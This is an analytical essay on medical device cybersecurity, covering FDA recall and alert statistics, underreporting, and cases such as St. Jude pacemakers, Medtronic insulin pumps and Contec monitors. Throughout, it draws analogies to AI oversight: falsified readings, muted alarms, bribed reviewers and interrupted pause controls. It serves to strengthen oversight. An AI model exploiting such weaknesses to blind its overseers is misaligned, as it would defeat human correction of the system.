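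Manufacturers' reports also left out security problems. Researchers had shown that they could interfere with a defibrillator in 2008 and with an insulin pump in 2010. Makers of the riskiest devices must tell the FDA each year about defects described in the scientific literature that they know of or reasonably should know of. GAO found no mention of this research in the annual reports it reviewed for the two devices.

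Underreporting greatly weakens the evidence from an empty database. Suppose patients use 100,000 insulin pumps for a year and nobody reports an attack. If every attack led to a report, and attacks were independent of each other, the true rate would probably be below 3 attacks per 100,000 pumps a year, because any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no reports. Nobody knows what proportion of attacks lead to a recognisable report, but if it were only one in a hundred, the limit would rise to 300 attacks per 100,000 pumps a year.

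### From one recall to 68

The FDA marked its cybersecurity team's tenth anniversary with an undated summary of the team's work, *Medical Device Cybersecurity*. It counts 68 recalls related to cybersecurity, 17 safety alerts, 479 vulnerabilities and 13 incidents, but doesn't list them or explain how the team counted them. The number of alerts agrees with Menon's *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026), which found 18 between June 2013 and January 2025, 17 of them by September 2022. The alerts are mostly about weaknesses that someone could exploit rather than actual breaches, despite Menon's title.

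Sixty-eight recalls are still a small share of the total. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or nearly 800 a year. The cybersecurity team's figure averages about seven a year, which is less than 1% of that total if the two counts use the same unit. However, a single recall can cover many devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes one security recall that affected more than 90,000 insulin pump users and another that covered more than 64,000 pumps.

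Kramer and colleagues had found one security recall in about nine years of records. Part of the increase since then may come from different methods, since they searched for a single word and the FDA made its own selection. But devices may also have had more weaknesses, people may have looked harder for them, or the FDA and manufacturers may have begun to treat more of them as defects.

The FDA issued 4 alerts from 2013 to 2017 and 14 from 2018 to January 2025, and Menon favours the explanation that weaknesses became more common. Devices with more software and network connections plausibly do have more weaknesses, but the alerts are a poor measure of this. Thirteen of the later 14 came between April 2018 and September 2022, followed by none for more than two years. Weaknesses can't have almost disappeared during that time, so the number of alerts must depend heavily on what researchers publish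 and what the FDA chooses to announce. Menon also rated 17 of the 18 alerts as high severity without using a formal scoring system.

There is better evidence that people searched harder. Independent researchers prompted several of the alerts, including those of May 2015 and January 2017. Five alerts concern software components that many manufacturers share, so research on such a component for another industry can prompt a warning about medical devices. The FDA's attention also increased. In 2012 its officials told GAO that until recently they had not considered deliberate attacks a realistic possibility. Manufacturers probably changed the most, and they matter most because they identified the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls from 2020 to 2024.

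The definition of a defect also widened in practice. A correction that the 2016 guidance calls for can count as a recall, even if nobody has exploited the weakness. Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025) reports that the rate of US government advisories about weaknesses in medical devices has risen by 386% since that guidance. Medcrypt attributes the rise to greater openness, although it sells security products and might be expected to blame growing danger.

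More searching and a wider definition probably explain most of the increase. The devices that researchers tampered with in 2008 and 2010 were already on the market when the databases were almost empty, so at least some of the weaknesses existed before anyone counted them. The FDA's totals therefore measure the work of researchers, companies and officials better than they measure the danger to patients.

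### No known injuries

The FDA says it knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in any of the cases covered by its alerts, and of no one deliberately targeting a particular device in clinical use. It said much the same in its first alert, in June 2013, and the statement was still on its website in March 2026.

The team's 13 incidents don't necessarily contradict this, because malware can spread to a device without anyone targeting it. But the trade website Control Global takes a very different view in *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people*. Its examples include the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive, sometimes fatal overdoses in the 1980s. Nobody caused these overdoses on purpose, so they are evidence for better software testing, not for a duty to protect devices from attackers.

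The FDA's statement also depends on the reporting system that missed the infections at the veterans' hospitals. The statement is fairly strong evidence that there have been no large attacks, since staff would notice if every pump on a ward failed at once. It is weaker evidence that there have been no isolated attacks, because a single wrong dose looks like a nurse's mistake or a faulty pump.

Researchers found dangerous weaknesses, manufacturers corrected many of them, and nobody exploited them to hurt a patient. One could conclude from this record that the FDA acted in time, or that it spent two decades regulating a risk that had not materialised.

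The more sceptical conclusion fits the evidence about the past better. The FDA knew of no injuries in 2013 either, when it asked much less of manufacturers. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) cites an FBI notice that 53% of the connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals still had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. Anyone who wanted to hurt patients this way would have had plenty of opportunities, so a lack of motive probably explains the absence of known injuries better than the FDA's rules do.

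The rules could still be justified, because attackers' motives can change much faster than a hospital can replace its equipment, and an attack on a pacemaker could kill. The FDA's case for acting rests on how severe an attack could be and on demonstrations that one is possible. Evidence that the rules prevented attacks would strengthen that case, but the databases can't provide it because they don't record attacks that would have happened under weaker rules.

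### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware can harm patients without anyone tampering with a medical device. Criminals lock a hospital's data and demand payment to restore access. Patients can suffer if doctors can't open medical records or the hospital has to postpone an operation, even if every infusion pump still gives the correct dose.

The two problems sometimes overlap. GAO reports that a ransomware attack in 2017 affected devices from at least two manufacturers. But GAO says that incidents affecting devices are uncommon, and the US health department said in 2023 that the available data did not show that device weaknesses were among the most common ways for attackers to get into hospital systems.

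Citing all the harm from hospital ransomware as evidence for device security rules would therefore be misleading, because a well-protected pump doesn't help a hospital whose appointment system is locked. Some attacks on AI oversight would be similar. If ransomware shut down a city's whole network, the welfare office's reviewers would lose access to their review screens, and a backup procedure would help them more than better protection for those screens.

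### A category for compromised oversight

Newer studies suggest that the databases still classify security problems badly. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* covers 43,100 recalls with 42 root causes. Six of these causes relate directly to software, but none is labeled as security, and the closest is "software in the use environment". According to Control Global, a December 2025 article in *IEEE Spectrum* placed cybersecurity in this category, together with problems in supporting software such as phone apps. Anyone counting security recalls therefore has to read the descriptions.

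Adverse event reports have the same limitation. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, and another 295, about a fifth of the total, didn't specify a problem. None of the most frequent categories was about security. If an intruder had changed a patient's glucose readings, the report would probably have appeared among the 73 under "high readings" or the 7 under "low readings". The categories alone can't show whether any of those 80 reports involved an attack.

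A database of failures in AI oversight could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its only categories were "system error" and "human error". If Jonas, the welfare reviewer, took a bribe to reject a correct flag, his decision would appear as human error. Legislators might then find no bribery in the figures and conclude that they didn't need a rule against it. Reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act would be even less informative, because the article covers only serious harm.

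Researchers won't identify any cases of compromised oversight in a database that has no category for it. But the 10 codes in MAUDE show that adding a category isn't enough. The reporting form should also record the cause separately from the symptom, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Someone could then report a false reading on a screen as possibly deliberate without having to prove it. The form should accept reports of failed attacks too.

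Officials can't make up for poor categories by reading every report. FDA staff told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year. A regulator also can't rely on reports alone, because a bribed overseer won't report himself. The Department of Veterans Affairs found infections because it counted them itself, and a regulator could recheck a sample of overseers' decisions in the same way. It could also file test reports, as Kramer's co-author did, to measure how many reach the right officials and how long they take.

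## Recalls of infusion pumps, pacemakers, insulin pumps and ventilators

Individual cases can show what totals of recalls and alerts don't, namely what persuades a manufacturer or the FDA to act on a weakness and how the remedy affects patients. Tampering with Hospira's infusion pumps, St. Jude's pacemakers, Medtronic's insulin pumps or Baxter's ventilators could have seriously harmed a patient. The manufacturers and the FDA knew of no attack that had hurt a patient, so they had to weigh the risk of an attack that might never happen against the cost and danger of preventing it.

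### Hospira's infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient at a set rate. On 13 May 2015 the FDA warned hospitals about Hospira's LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5 pumps, after an independent researcher had published information about weaknesses in them. On 31 July the FDA issued a stronger warning about another Hospira pump, the Symbiq. Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that an unauthorised person could control the pump and change the dose, so a patient might get too much or too little of a drug.

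The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) "strongly encourage[s]" hospitals to stop using the Symbiq and switch to other pumps. The advice drew strong reactions, as shown by titles such as Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk* and Thibault's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* (2015).

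The case is a weaker precedent than those titles imply. The FDA gave advice, not an order, and Hospira had already stopped making and distributing the Symbiq for unrelated reasons. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), the FDA had banned imports of the pump from Hospira's Costa Rican factory in 2012 because of uncorrected quality problems. In 2013 Hospira announced that it would retire the pump in May 2015 and remove it from the market completely by December. The FDA was therefore asking hospitals to replace the pump about five months early at most, and Hospira was already helping them do so.

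The LifeCare pumps reportedly had similar weaknesses, but the FDA did not advise hospitals to stop using them, as the law firm Baker Donelson noted in *FDA's Cybersecurity Alert Puts Medical Device Users on Notice* (2015). The most likely explanation is that hospitals could give up the Symbiq more easily, but this is a guess because the Symbiq alert didn't discuss the LifeCare pumps.

Hospira replied that it knew of no breach of its devices in a clinical setting. It added that an attacker would first have to get through several layers of the hospital's network security, according to Snell & Wilmer. That may have been true of a well-run hospital, but patients' safety then depended on networks that neither Hospira nor the FDA controlled. Hospira also offered Symbiq customers a software update with extra protections for the pump's last few months on the market, according to the news report *FDA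 warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps*.

While they looked for other pumps, hospitals could disconnect the Symbiq from their networks. But staff would then have to update each pump's drug library, its stored information about drugs and doses, by hand. The FDA warned that this was laborious and prone to entry errors. Suppose a hospital has 300 pumps and its staff make a mistake in one update in a hundred. After each round of updates, about three pumps would hold wrong information, and a patient connected to one of them might get the wrong dose even without an attack.

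Hospira hadn't said how many Symbiq pumps were still in use, and other companies continued to sell them. The public therefore couldn't tell how many patients the weakness put at risk, or how many the switch would affect.

### St. Jude's pacemakers

A pacemaker is an implant that sends small electrical pulses to the heart to stop it from beating too slowly. In August 2016 the security research firm MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published what they described as weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's heart implants. This was part of a plan to short St. Jude's shares, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so Muddy Waters would profit if the news made the share price fall.

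St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Other researchers tried to reproduce the conditions Muddy Waters described and found no effect on the implant's essential functions.

The dispute was about whether the weaknesses existed and how dangerous they were. MedSec was right that they existed. The FDA confirmed weaknesses in January 2017, and in *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, credits MedSec with identifying those in the pacemakers. An attacker could use them to change how the implant paced the heart or to drain its battery quickly, but it remained unclear how likely such an attack was.

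A researcher who profits from alarm has a reason to exaggerate, but St. Jude also had a reason to play the problem down. The main objection to how MedSec and Muddy Waters disclosed the problem is that patients learned of the danger before any remedy existed. Coordinated disclosure is meant to avoid this, and US law has since required manufacturers to plan for it. No one can know whether St. Jude would have fixed the implants as quickly without the publicity.

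In January 2017, about five months after the disclosure, Abbott released an update for the bedside transmitters that send data from the implants to doctors. It had completed its purchase of St. Jude only days earlier. Menon explains that the transmitters installed the update automatically, so patients only had to keep them connected.

Abbott took longer to update the pacemakers themselves, releasing a fix on 29 August 2017, a year after the disclosure. It applied to about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States and, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*, another 280,000 elsewhere. An outside security firm checked that the update worked, and the FDA approved it. In April 2018 Abbott released a similar update for its implanted defibrillators, which can also give the heart a strong shock to correct a dangerous rhythm.

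Abbott (2017) called the pacemaker fix a "planned update", while Fortune (2017) called it a voluntary recall. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, later described it as the FDA's first recall over a cybersecurity risk, though the radiotherapy recall that Kramer and colleagues found was arguably an earlier one. Nobody had to return a pacemaker, and the FDA advised against removing them.

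Patients did have to see a doctor or technician. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the update took about three minutes, and that the FDA advised doctors to discuss it with patients at their next regular visit and decide together whether it was appropriate. During the update, a pacemaker works in a simpler backup mode at 67 beats a minute. A defibrillator can't give a shock during that time, so the equipment won't start the update if the patient's heart is beating dangerously fast.

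### A small known risk against an unknown one

Doctors and patients had to weigh the risk of updating a pacemaker, which they could estimate, against the risk of an attack, which nobody could estimate. When Abbott released the update, it published the failure rates St. Jude had seen in earlier updates, and the security company Sophos reported them. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) later gave the actual rate of incomplete updates, and Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) gave the complications in about 406,000 updates of pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. The last column applies each rate to all 465,000 American pacemaker patients.

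| Outcome | Basis | Rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software reloads after an incomplete update | Earlier updates | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its settings | Earlier updates | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | Earlier updates | 0.003% | 14 |
| Pacemaker stays in backup mode after an incomplete update | 2017 update | 0.62% | 2,883 |
| Discomfort from backup mode | 406,000 updates | 0.020% | 93 |
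| Minor harm, such as dizziness | 406,000 updates | 0.007% | 33 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 406,000 updates | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Further surgery | 406,000 updates | 0.004% | 19 |

Incomplete updates were more common than the earlier experience suggested, although the categories differ slightly. The FDA said that the 2017 update had not harmed any patients, so most of these failures were probably just a nuisance. The serious outcomes in Abbott's figures, major harm and further surgery, occur in 0.0042% of updates, or about 4 in 100,000. If all 465,000 patients had the update, about 20 would suffer one of these outcomes, and nearly all of them would need an operation they could otherwise have avoided.

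For the patients as a group, the update is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than about 20 equally serious injuries from attacks over the remaining life of the pacemakers. If it stopped only half of all attacks, it would be worthwhile only if attacks would otherwise cause more than about 40 such injuries.

The update only has to prevent more than 20 injuries among 465,000 people to be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have caused that many. The lack of known attacks is a poor guide to the risk, because one attacker might hurt many patients at once. If the only realistic danger is a single attack that seriously injures 1,000 people, the update is worthwhile when that attack has more than a 2% chance of happening, since 2% of 1,000 is 20. A sensible person could estimate that chance at 0.1% or at 5%, and the available evidence wouldn't show which is right.

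The same reasoning supports the FDA's advice against removing the pacemakers. If surgery to replace a pacemaker seriously harmed one patient in a hundred, replacing all 465,000 would harm 4,650 people, more than 200 times as many as the update. The risk of an attack would have to be that many times higher to justify surgery than to justify the update.

A doctor could also reasonably update one patient's pacemaker and leave another's alone. All of Abbott's new implants already had the protection, so a patient due for a new pacemaker in six months needed the update for only those six months, while another might keep the same pacemaker for ten years. The update carried the same one-off risk for both, about 4 in 100,000. To justify that risk, the yearly risk of a serious attack would have to exceed about 8 in 100,000 for the first patient, but only about 0.4 in 100,000 for the second.

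A failed update was also more dangerous for patients whose hearts depend on constant pacing, because they could die if the pacemaker stopped. According to RAPS, Abbott said that doctors should update these patients' pacemakers only where they had temporary pacing equipment and a replacement pacemaker available.

These calculations are rough. Abbott didn't give separate surgery rates for pacemakers and defibrillators, and some of the defibrillators needed replacing because of an existing hardware fault. Abbott expected new software for the doctors' equipment to prevent this problem within months and halve the overall rate of further surgery. Patients with those defibrillators therefore had a reason to wait that pacemaker patients did not. Abbott also collected the figures itself and wanted doctors to install the update.

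### How many patients had the update

In 2017 Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Two years later, the company estimated that about 25% of all its active pacemakers and defibrillators had been updated. By then, Abbott and the FDA were recommending the update for every eligible patient, whereas the FDA had originally advised deciding case by case.

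Elsevier's press release *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) also puts the share who got the update below 25%, for certain Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators. Neither figure is specific to the 465,000 American pacemaker patients, but both suggest that most people who could have had the update went without it for years.

Some patients may have weighed the risks and declined the update, while others may never have discussed it with a doctor. The press release describes a patient whose defibrillator gave her unnecessary shocks, probably because it lacked the update. Since the FDA still knows of no patient injured in a cybersecurity incident, the cause was presumably an ordinary malfunction that the update would have prevented. If so, a comparison that counts only attacks understates the update's benefits.

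Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, asked 2,666 American adults to imagine that they needed a pacemaker. They chose between one that connects to the internet, so that doctors can monitor it remotely, and an unconnected one that is harder to attack but makes doctors more likely to miss a problem. About 66% preferred the connected one. The share was 74.5% among those who read that a hacker could steal their data and 59.9% among those who read that a hacker could endanger their physical safety.

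People were also less likely to choose the connected pacemaker if they read that the chance of an attack was uncertain than if they read that it was low. An honest doctor would have had to tell St. Jude's patients that the chance was uncertain.

The researchers then told participants that someone had discovered a weakness in the connected pacemaker, and asked whether they would switch off its connection. Participants tended to stick with their original preference. Longer, more detailed warnings made them more confident in the device's security, especially when the warning came from a regulator such as the FDA. This suggests that regulators can explain a weakness fully without causing panic. But participants made a hypothetical choice online, and only 6% had a medical device, so patients who depend on a device to stay alive might react differently.

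### Medtronic's insulin pumps

People with diabetes can wear a pump that supplies insulin continuously. On 27 June 2019 the FDA warned that certain Medtronic MiniMed pumps had security weaknesses that could let someone change their settings. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

The FDA doesn't say in its list of alerts who found the weaknesses. The general danger had been known since researchers interfered with an insulin pump in 2010, but that doesn't prove Medtronic knew about the weaknesses in these models.

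Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update. It recalled 11 models, and the FDA recommended that patients replace them with better-protected models. Until their replacements arrived, patients were to keep the pump and anything connected to it under their control, keep its serial number private, pay attention to its alarms and check their blood sugar regularly, as Menon reports.

In the interim, much of the protection therefore depended on the patients. A careful adult could probably manage it, but a patient who was very ill or easily confused might not notice an unexpected change. At first, someone used to the old controls might also set the wrong dose on the new pump, with the same result as an attack. Training can reduce this risk, and changing pumps doesn't require surgery.

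Three months earlier, the FDA had warned about weaknesses in Medtronic's implanted heart devices and recommended that patients continue to use them as intended. An attack on a heart device could be at least as dangerous as one on an insulin pump. But replacing a heart device requires surgery, while a patient can take off an insulin pump at home. The FDA didn't compare the two cases, but the need for surgery would explain much of the difference between its recommendations.

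In 2022 the FDA warned about a weakness in newer Medtronic pumps that could also lead to a wrong dose. This time Medtronic issued a correction with precautions for users, and the FDA's alert did not recommend replacing the pumps. A possible overdose was therefore not enough by itself for the FDA to advise patients to stop using a pump.

### Baxter's ventilators

The Life2000 ventilator helps adults breathe, at home or in a hospital. Baxter found a security weakness in it through its own testing. Someone with access to an unattended ventilator could change its settings or read its data. Baxter's *Urgent Medical Device Recall* (2025), a letter to patients at home, describes this as unlikely but warns that the ventilator might then fail to deliver air properly.

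CISA (2024) published an advisory about the ventilator on 14 November 2024. Baxter began the recall 144 days later, on 7 April 2025. That is more than twice the 60 days that the FDA's 2016 guidance recommends for fixing an unacceptable risk, although Baxter may have considered the risk acceptable at first or suggested temporary precautions.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Welch Allyn Life2000* (2025) lists 4,881 units worldwide and says the manufacturer, Baxter, recalled them because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. Class 1 is the most serious type of recall. Baxter reported no serious injuries or deaths from the vulnerability. The FDA recorded the cause only as "software in the use environment".

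Baxter stopped making, selling and servicing the Life2000 and told patients to ask their doctors about other treatments and to find a new equipment supplier. Its letter gives no reason for removing the ventilators instead of repairing them.

In its *Recall Alert*, the FDA told people to stop using the Life2000 and ask their doctors about replacements. Someone who needs the ventilator to breathe would have to get a replacement before they stopped using it. Baxter promised to support patients' treatment on the Life2000 until they had found an alternative. Until then, patients were not to leave the ventilator unattended in public or unsecured places. If they suspected that a stranger had gained access to it, Baxter would help them check the settings.

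In September 2024 Baxter had also written to patients about problems with the ventilator's low gas pressure alarms, and in December about battery chargers that could fail. The charger problem could leave the ventilator unable to work, and the FDA also put that correction in its most serious class (*Continuous Ventilator Correction*). When Baxter decided to withdraw the ventilator, it said it would keep replacing faulty chargers but would no longer update devices affected by the alarm problem, so patients had to rely on those devices while they waited for another ventilator.

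Naomi Schwartz (2025), in *The recall that reframed cyber risk*, considers the recall a clear sign that the FDA now treats security weaknesses like other serious safety problems. The FDA's classification supports this. But Baxter started the recall voluntarily, after two other safety notices in seven months. It may have decided for several reasons that the ventilator was no longer worth repairing, and the security weakness may have been only the last of them. The recall is stronger evidence that the FDA takes security weaknesses seriously than that a single weakness would be enough to remove a ventilator from the market.

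### When a possible attack was enough

The FDA warned people about these devices before anyone had been hurt. In each case, someone had found that interference was possible and could cause serious harm, which fits the FDA's 2016 test of exploitability and harm.

The FDA advised hospitals to stop using the Symbiq pump, which Hospira was already retiring, but not the LifeCare pumps. It recommended replacing insulin pumps that could not be fixed, but not pacemakers or other implanted heart devices. The threshold for withdrawing a device seems to have depended heavily on what patients would lose without it and on whether the manufacturer had a safer remedy.

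The Life2000 ventilator fits this pattern less well. Its patients depended on it to breathe, and an attacker needed physical access to it. Under the 2016 test, a weakness that is hard to exploit but could kill is a borderline case. Either Baxter gave more weight to the possible deaths than to their low probability, or the ventilator's other faults had already made it less worth keeping in use.

A few well-known cases can't show how often manufacturers don't act on a weakness. A company that judges a weakness to be an acceptable risk may fix it later in a routine update that attracts no attention. The public therefore learns of many of the weaknesses that led to warnings, but few of those that a company decided could wait.

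### Who paid for the late remedies

Adding security after a device is in use moves some of the work and risk from the manufacturer to other people. Abbott had to develop an update for the pacemakers, but doctors and technicians had to install it. At three minutes each, 465,000 updates would take 23,250 hours, not counting the time to explain the risks and check the pacemaker afterwards. Patients bore the physical risk of a failed update.

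Hospital staff using the Symbiq had to update the pumps by hand or replace them sooner than planned. Medtronic's patients had to guard their old pumps and get used to new ones. Baxter lost a product, and the patients who used it had to arrange other breathing support. Patients who lived far from a specialist, or had trouble finding a new supplier, probably had the hardest time.

If the manufacturers had built in the protection from the start, they would probably have passed much of its cost on to buyers through higher prices, which would at least have spread it over everyone who bought the device. Building it in would also have avoided the one-off risk of updating a pacemaker inside someone's body. But designers can't foresee every weakness, so early security work would have reduced but not eliminated the need for later fixes.

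Abbott could update the software in pacemakers already inside patients, so a typical patient needed only a few extra minutes at a regular appointment. But Medtronic couldn't update its insulin pumps, so patients had to replace them. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to provide security updates, which should make cases like Medtronic's rarer as hospitals and patients replace old equipment.

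An update can still interrupt the protection it is meant to improve, as the defibrillator update does for about three minutes. At the welfare office, if the software company had to switch off the pause button to repair it, Anna and Jonas couldn't stop the system from withholding payments until the button worked again. The company could avoid this by pausing the system first, but claimants might then wait longer for their money if the office had no other way to pay them.

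## Patient monitors whose alarms and readings could be tampered with

A patient monitor measures a patient's condition but doesn't treat it, unlike a pump, pacemaker or ventilator. If an intruder tampers with the monitor, the patient's condition stays the same, but the nurse may no longer know what it is. Monitors are therefore the medical devices most like the oversight channel of an AI system, although the nurse is overseeing a person rather than software.

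### How a central nursing station works

Sensors on the patient's body measure signs such as heart rhythm, blood oxygen and blood pressure. A monitor beside the bed displays the readings and compares them with limits that staff have set, such as a heart rate between 50 and 120 beats a minute. Patients who can walk may carry a small transmitter instead, which sends the signals to a computer called a telemetry server. A network carries the readings to a central station, where one nurse can watch many patients on a few screens. If a reading crosses a limit, the station sounds an alarm and the nurse goes to the patient.

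GE Healthcare's ApexPro telemetry system checks for abnormal heart rhythms and readings outside set limits. Hospitals typically use it on wards for patients who are well enough to move around, according to PlainRecalls, a website that republishes FDA records. Nurses often can't see these patients from their desks, so they depend on the network and the alarm.

The alarm depends on the limits as well as the readings. If somebody raises the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 200, the alarm stays silent at 180 even though the readings are correct.

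### GE Healthcare's central stations

On 23 January 2020 the FDA warned hospitals about weaknesses that the security firm CyberMDX had found in certain GE central stations and telemetry servers. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Certain GE Healthcare Clinical Information Central Stations* (2020), an attacker could silence alarms, set off false ones and interfere with the alarms of connected bedside monitors. An attack might go unnoticed because the equipment could process it as normal network traffic. The FDA knew of no injuries, as was the case with its other security alerts.

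CISA's *GE CARESCAPE, ApexPro, and Clinical Information Center systems* adds that an intruder could change alarm limits or make a device unusable. CISA rated the severity of five of the six weaknesses 10 out of 10.

GE told hospitals that they could keep using the equipment. In its letter to them, *Security vulnerability of certain GE Central Stations and ApexPro Telemetry servers* (2020), GE Healthcare reasoned that the monitoring networks are isolated from other hospital networks, so an intruder would have to be on site. On its website, GE Healthcare (2020) was more careful, explaining that its instructions require isolation but that an attacker might get in through the general network of a hospital that hadn't followed them. GE accepted the score of 10 for such a hospital and suggested 8.2, which is still serious, for one with properly isolated networks.

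GE was still working on a software fix when the FDA issued its alert. Until the fix was ready, patients' safety depended on how well each hospital had set up its networks, as it had with Hospira's infusion pumps.

Hospitals heard about the problem before the public did. CyberMDX first reported the weaknesses on 18 September 2019, and GE wrote to its customers 55 days later, on 12 November. Health Canada had published *CIC Pro Clinical Information Center, ApexPro Telemetry Systems & CARESCAPE Central Station* (2019) by early December, and the FDA issued its alert 72 days after GE's letter. Telling hospitals first makes sense, because they could check their networks immediately and a public warning might also have alerted attackers.

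The recall of one central station model covered 41,848 units worldwide, according to PlainRecalls. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0726-2020* shows that it stayed open until 2 March 2026, more than six years after it began. This suggests that correcting oversight equipment on this scale is slow, although the stations were not necessarily exposed for all six years, since a hospital could isolate its network in the meantime.

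Like GE, Dräger had this problem. In September 2019 it recalled 5,634 patient monitors because security weaknesses could make them restart, lose their alarms or lose contact with the network (RegDataLab's *Z-0258-2020 Class II Ongoing*). A month later it recalled 12,204 telemetry devices over weaknesses that included exposure to tampering and spoofing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted source (RegDataLab's *Z-0372-2020 Class II Ongoing*).

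The FDA put these GE and Dräger recalls in Class II and the Baxter ventilator recall in Class I, the most serious class. A likely reason is that a silenced alarm, as in the incubator example, does harm only if something else also goes wrong. This reasoning is weaker for a whole ward than for one patient. Suppose each of 30 patients has a 2% chance on any day of an emergency that only the alarm would reveal in time. If an intruder silences every alarm for a day, there is a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, chance that at least one patient has such an emergency.

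### The dispute over Contec's monitors

On 30 January 2025 the FDA warned about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, which Epsimed also sold in the United States under its own name. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) reports that an outsider could control the monitor, corrupt its data or make it crash. An attacker might do this to every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. Once online, the monitor also sent patients' data outside the hospital or home.

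The FDA also reported that the software contained a backdoor, a hidden function that can let someone bypass security controls. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) explains that an outsider could use it to replace the monitor's software, and that the hospital would have no record of the change. Staff might then respond wrongly to the vital signs displayed.

CISA doubted that the function was an ordinary way to update the monitor. A proper update checks that the new software is genuine and records which version it installs, but this function did neither. The function also tried to contact an internet address that belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. CISA saw monitors try to reach that address but saw no reply.

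The security company Claroty examined a monitor and concluded that the function was probably designed carelessly. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, Claroty points out that Contec printed the address in its manual and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor itself.

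Claroty explains the address more convincingly, since a company hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to print the address in the manual. The missing checks that CISA found suspicious are also consistent with carelessness. However, neither argument proves what Contec intended. CISA revised its advisory on 25 February 2025 to add a related weakness that Claroty had reported, but the revised version, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, still uses the word "backdoor". CISA and Claroty disagree partly about that word, because the advisory describes what the function makes possible, while Claroty is more concerned with why it exists.

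A duty to secure oversight equipment would apply whether the flaw was a deliberate backdoor or a careless design, because an attacker can exploit one as easily as the other. Claroty agreed that hospitals should deal with the problem as a priority. But the manufacturer's intent does matter for punishment, and for whether hospitals can trust its other products.

In June 2025, the Florida Attorney General subpoenaed Contec and Epsimed, alleging that they may have misled buyers about the monitor's quality and security (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). On 9 March 2026, the governor of Texas ordered a review of whether to put both models on the state's list of prohibited technology (Office of the Texas Governor, *Chinese Manufactured Patient Monitoring Devices*; date from University of Houston, *Prohibited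 Technologies*).

Contec sent CISA two trial versions of a fix in late 2024, but CISA found that the function was still in the second. In July 2025 the FDA announced a fix that removes the monitor's networking completely. This protects the readings from remote interference, but nurses can then read the monitor only in the patient's room, so the fix suits hospitals with enough staff to visit the bedside.

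### A blank screen and a false reading

The FDA advised staff who used the Contec monitor to check that its readings matched the patient's condition. The advice is necessary because a nurse who sees a false normal reading has no other reason to be suspicious.

Two accidental faults in GE's equipment illustrate the difference. In one, described in an FDA recall notice, the central station could lose a patient's heart and oxygen readings, but it displayed "NO COMM" or "OFF NETWORK" when this happened. In the other, the station might give no alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm (AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0175-2020*). A nurse who sees "NO COMM" knows to check on the patient, but if no alarm sounds, she will probably assume that the patient is fine.

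Suppose a nurse visits each patient every four hours, and one patient's heart develops a dangerous rhythm at a random time between visits. If his screen has gone blank, she might notice within five minutes and go to his bed. If it shows a false normal rhythm, she may not find out until her next visit, on average two hours later, and he could be dead by then.

GE's other security notices apply similar reasoning. The company saw no risk to patients from a weakness in its ultrasound scanners because, at worst, a scanner would obviously stop working. It also expected no harm from a weakness that let an intruder silence alarms on its anaesthesia machines. The intruder could silence an alarm only after it had sounded, the warning stayed on the screen, and any new alarm would still sound. A clinician was also watching the machine throughout. GE had an interest in calling these risks low, but AI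 oversight systems should also be designed so that muting one warning can't suppress the next.

Losing a whole ward's monitors may still put more patients in danger than one false reading, because three nurses can't watch 30 patients at once. False alarms are also dangerous, because nurses who keep responding to them may start to ignore real ones.

The same weakness can let an attacker either fake a patient's vital signs or disable the monitor. Claroty demonstrated both on the Contec device at a conference in 2022. A criminal who wants a ransom would disable the monitor, since the hospital has to notice the attack before it will pay. Someone who wants to hurt a patient without being caught would prefer to fake the vital signs.

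### The dashboard of an AI system

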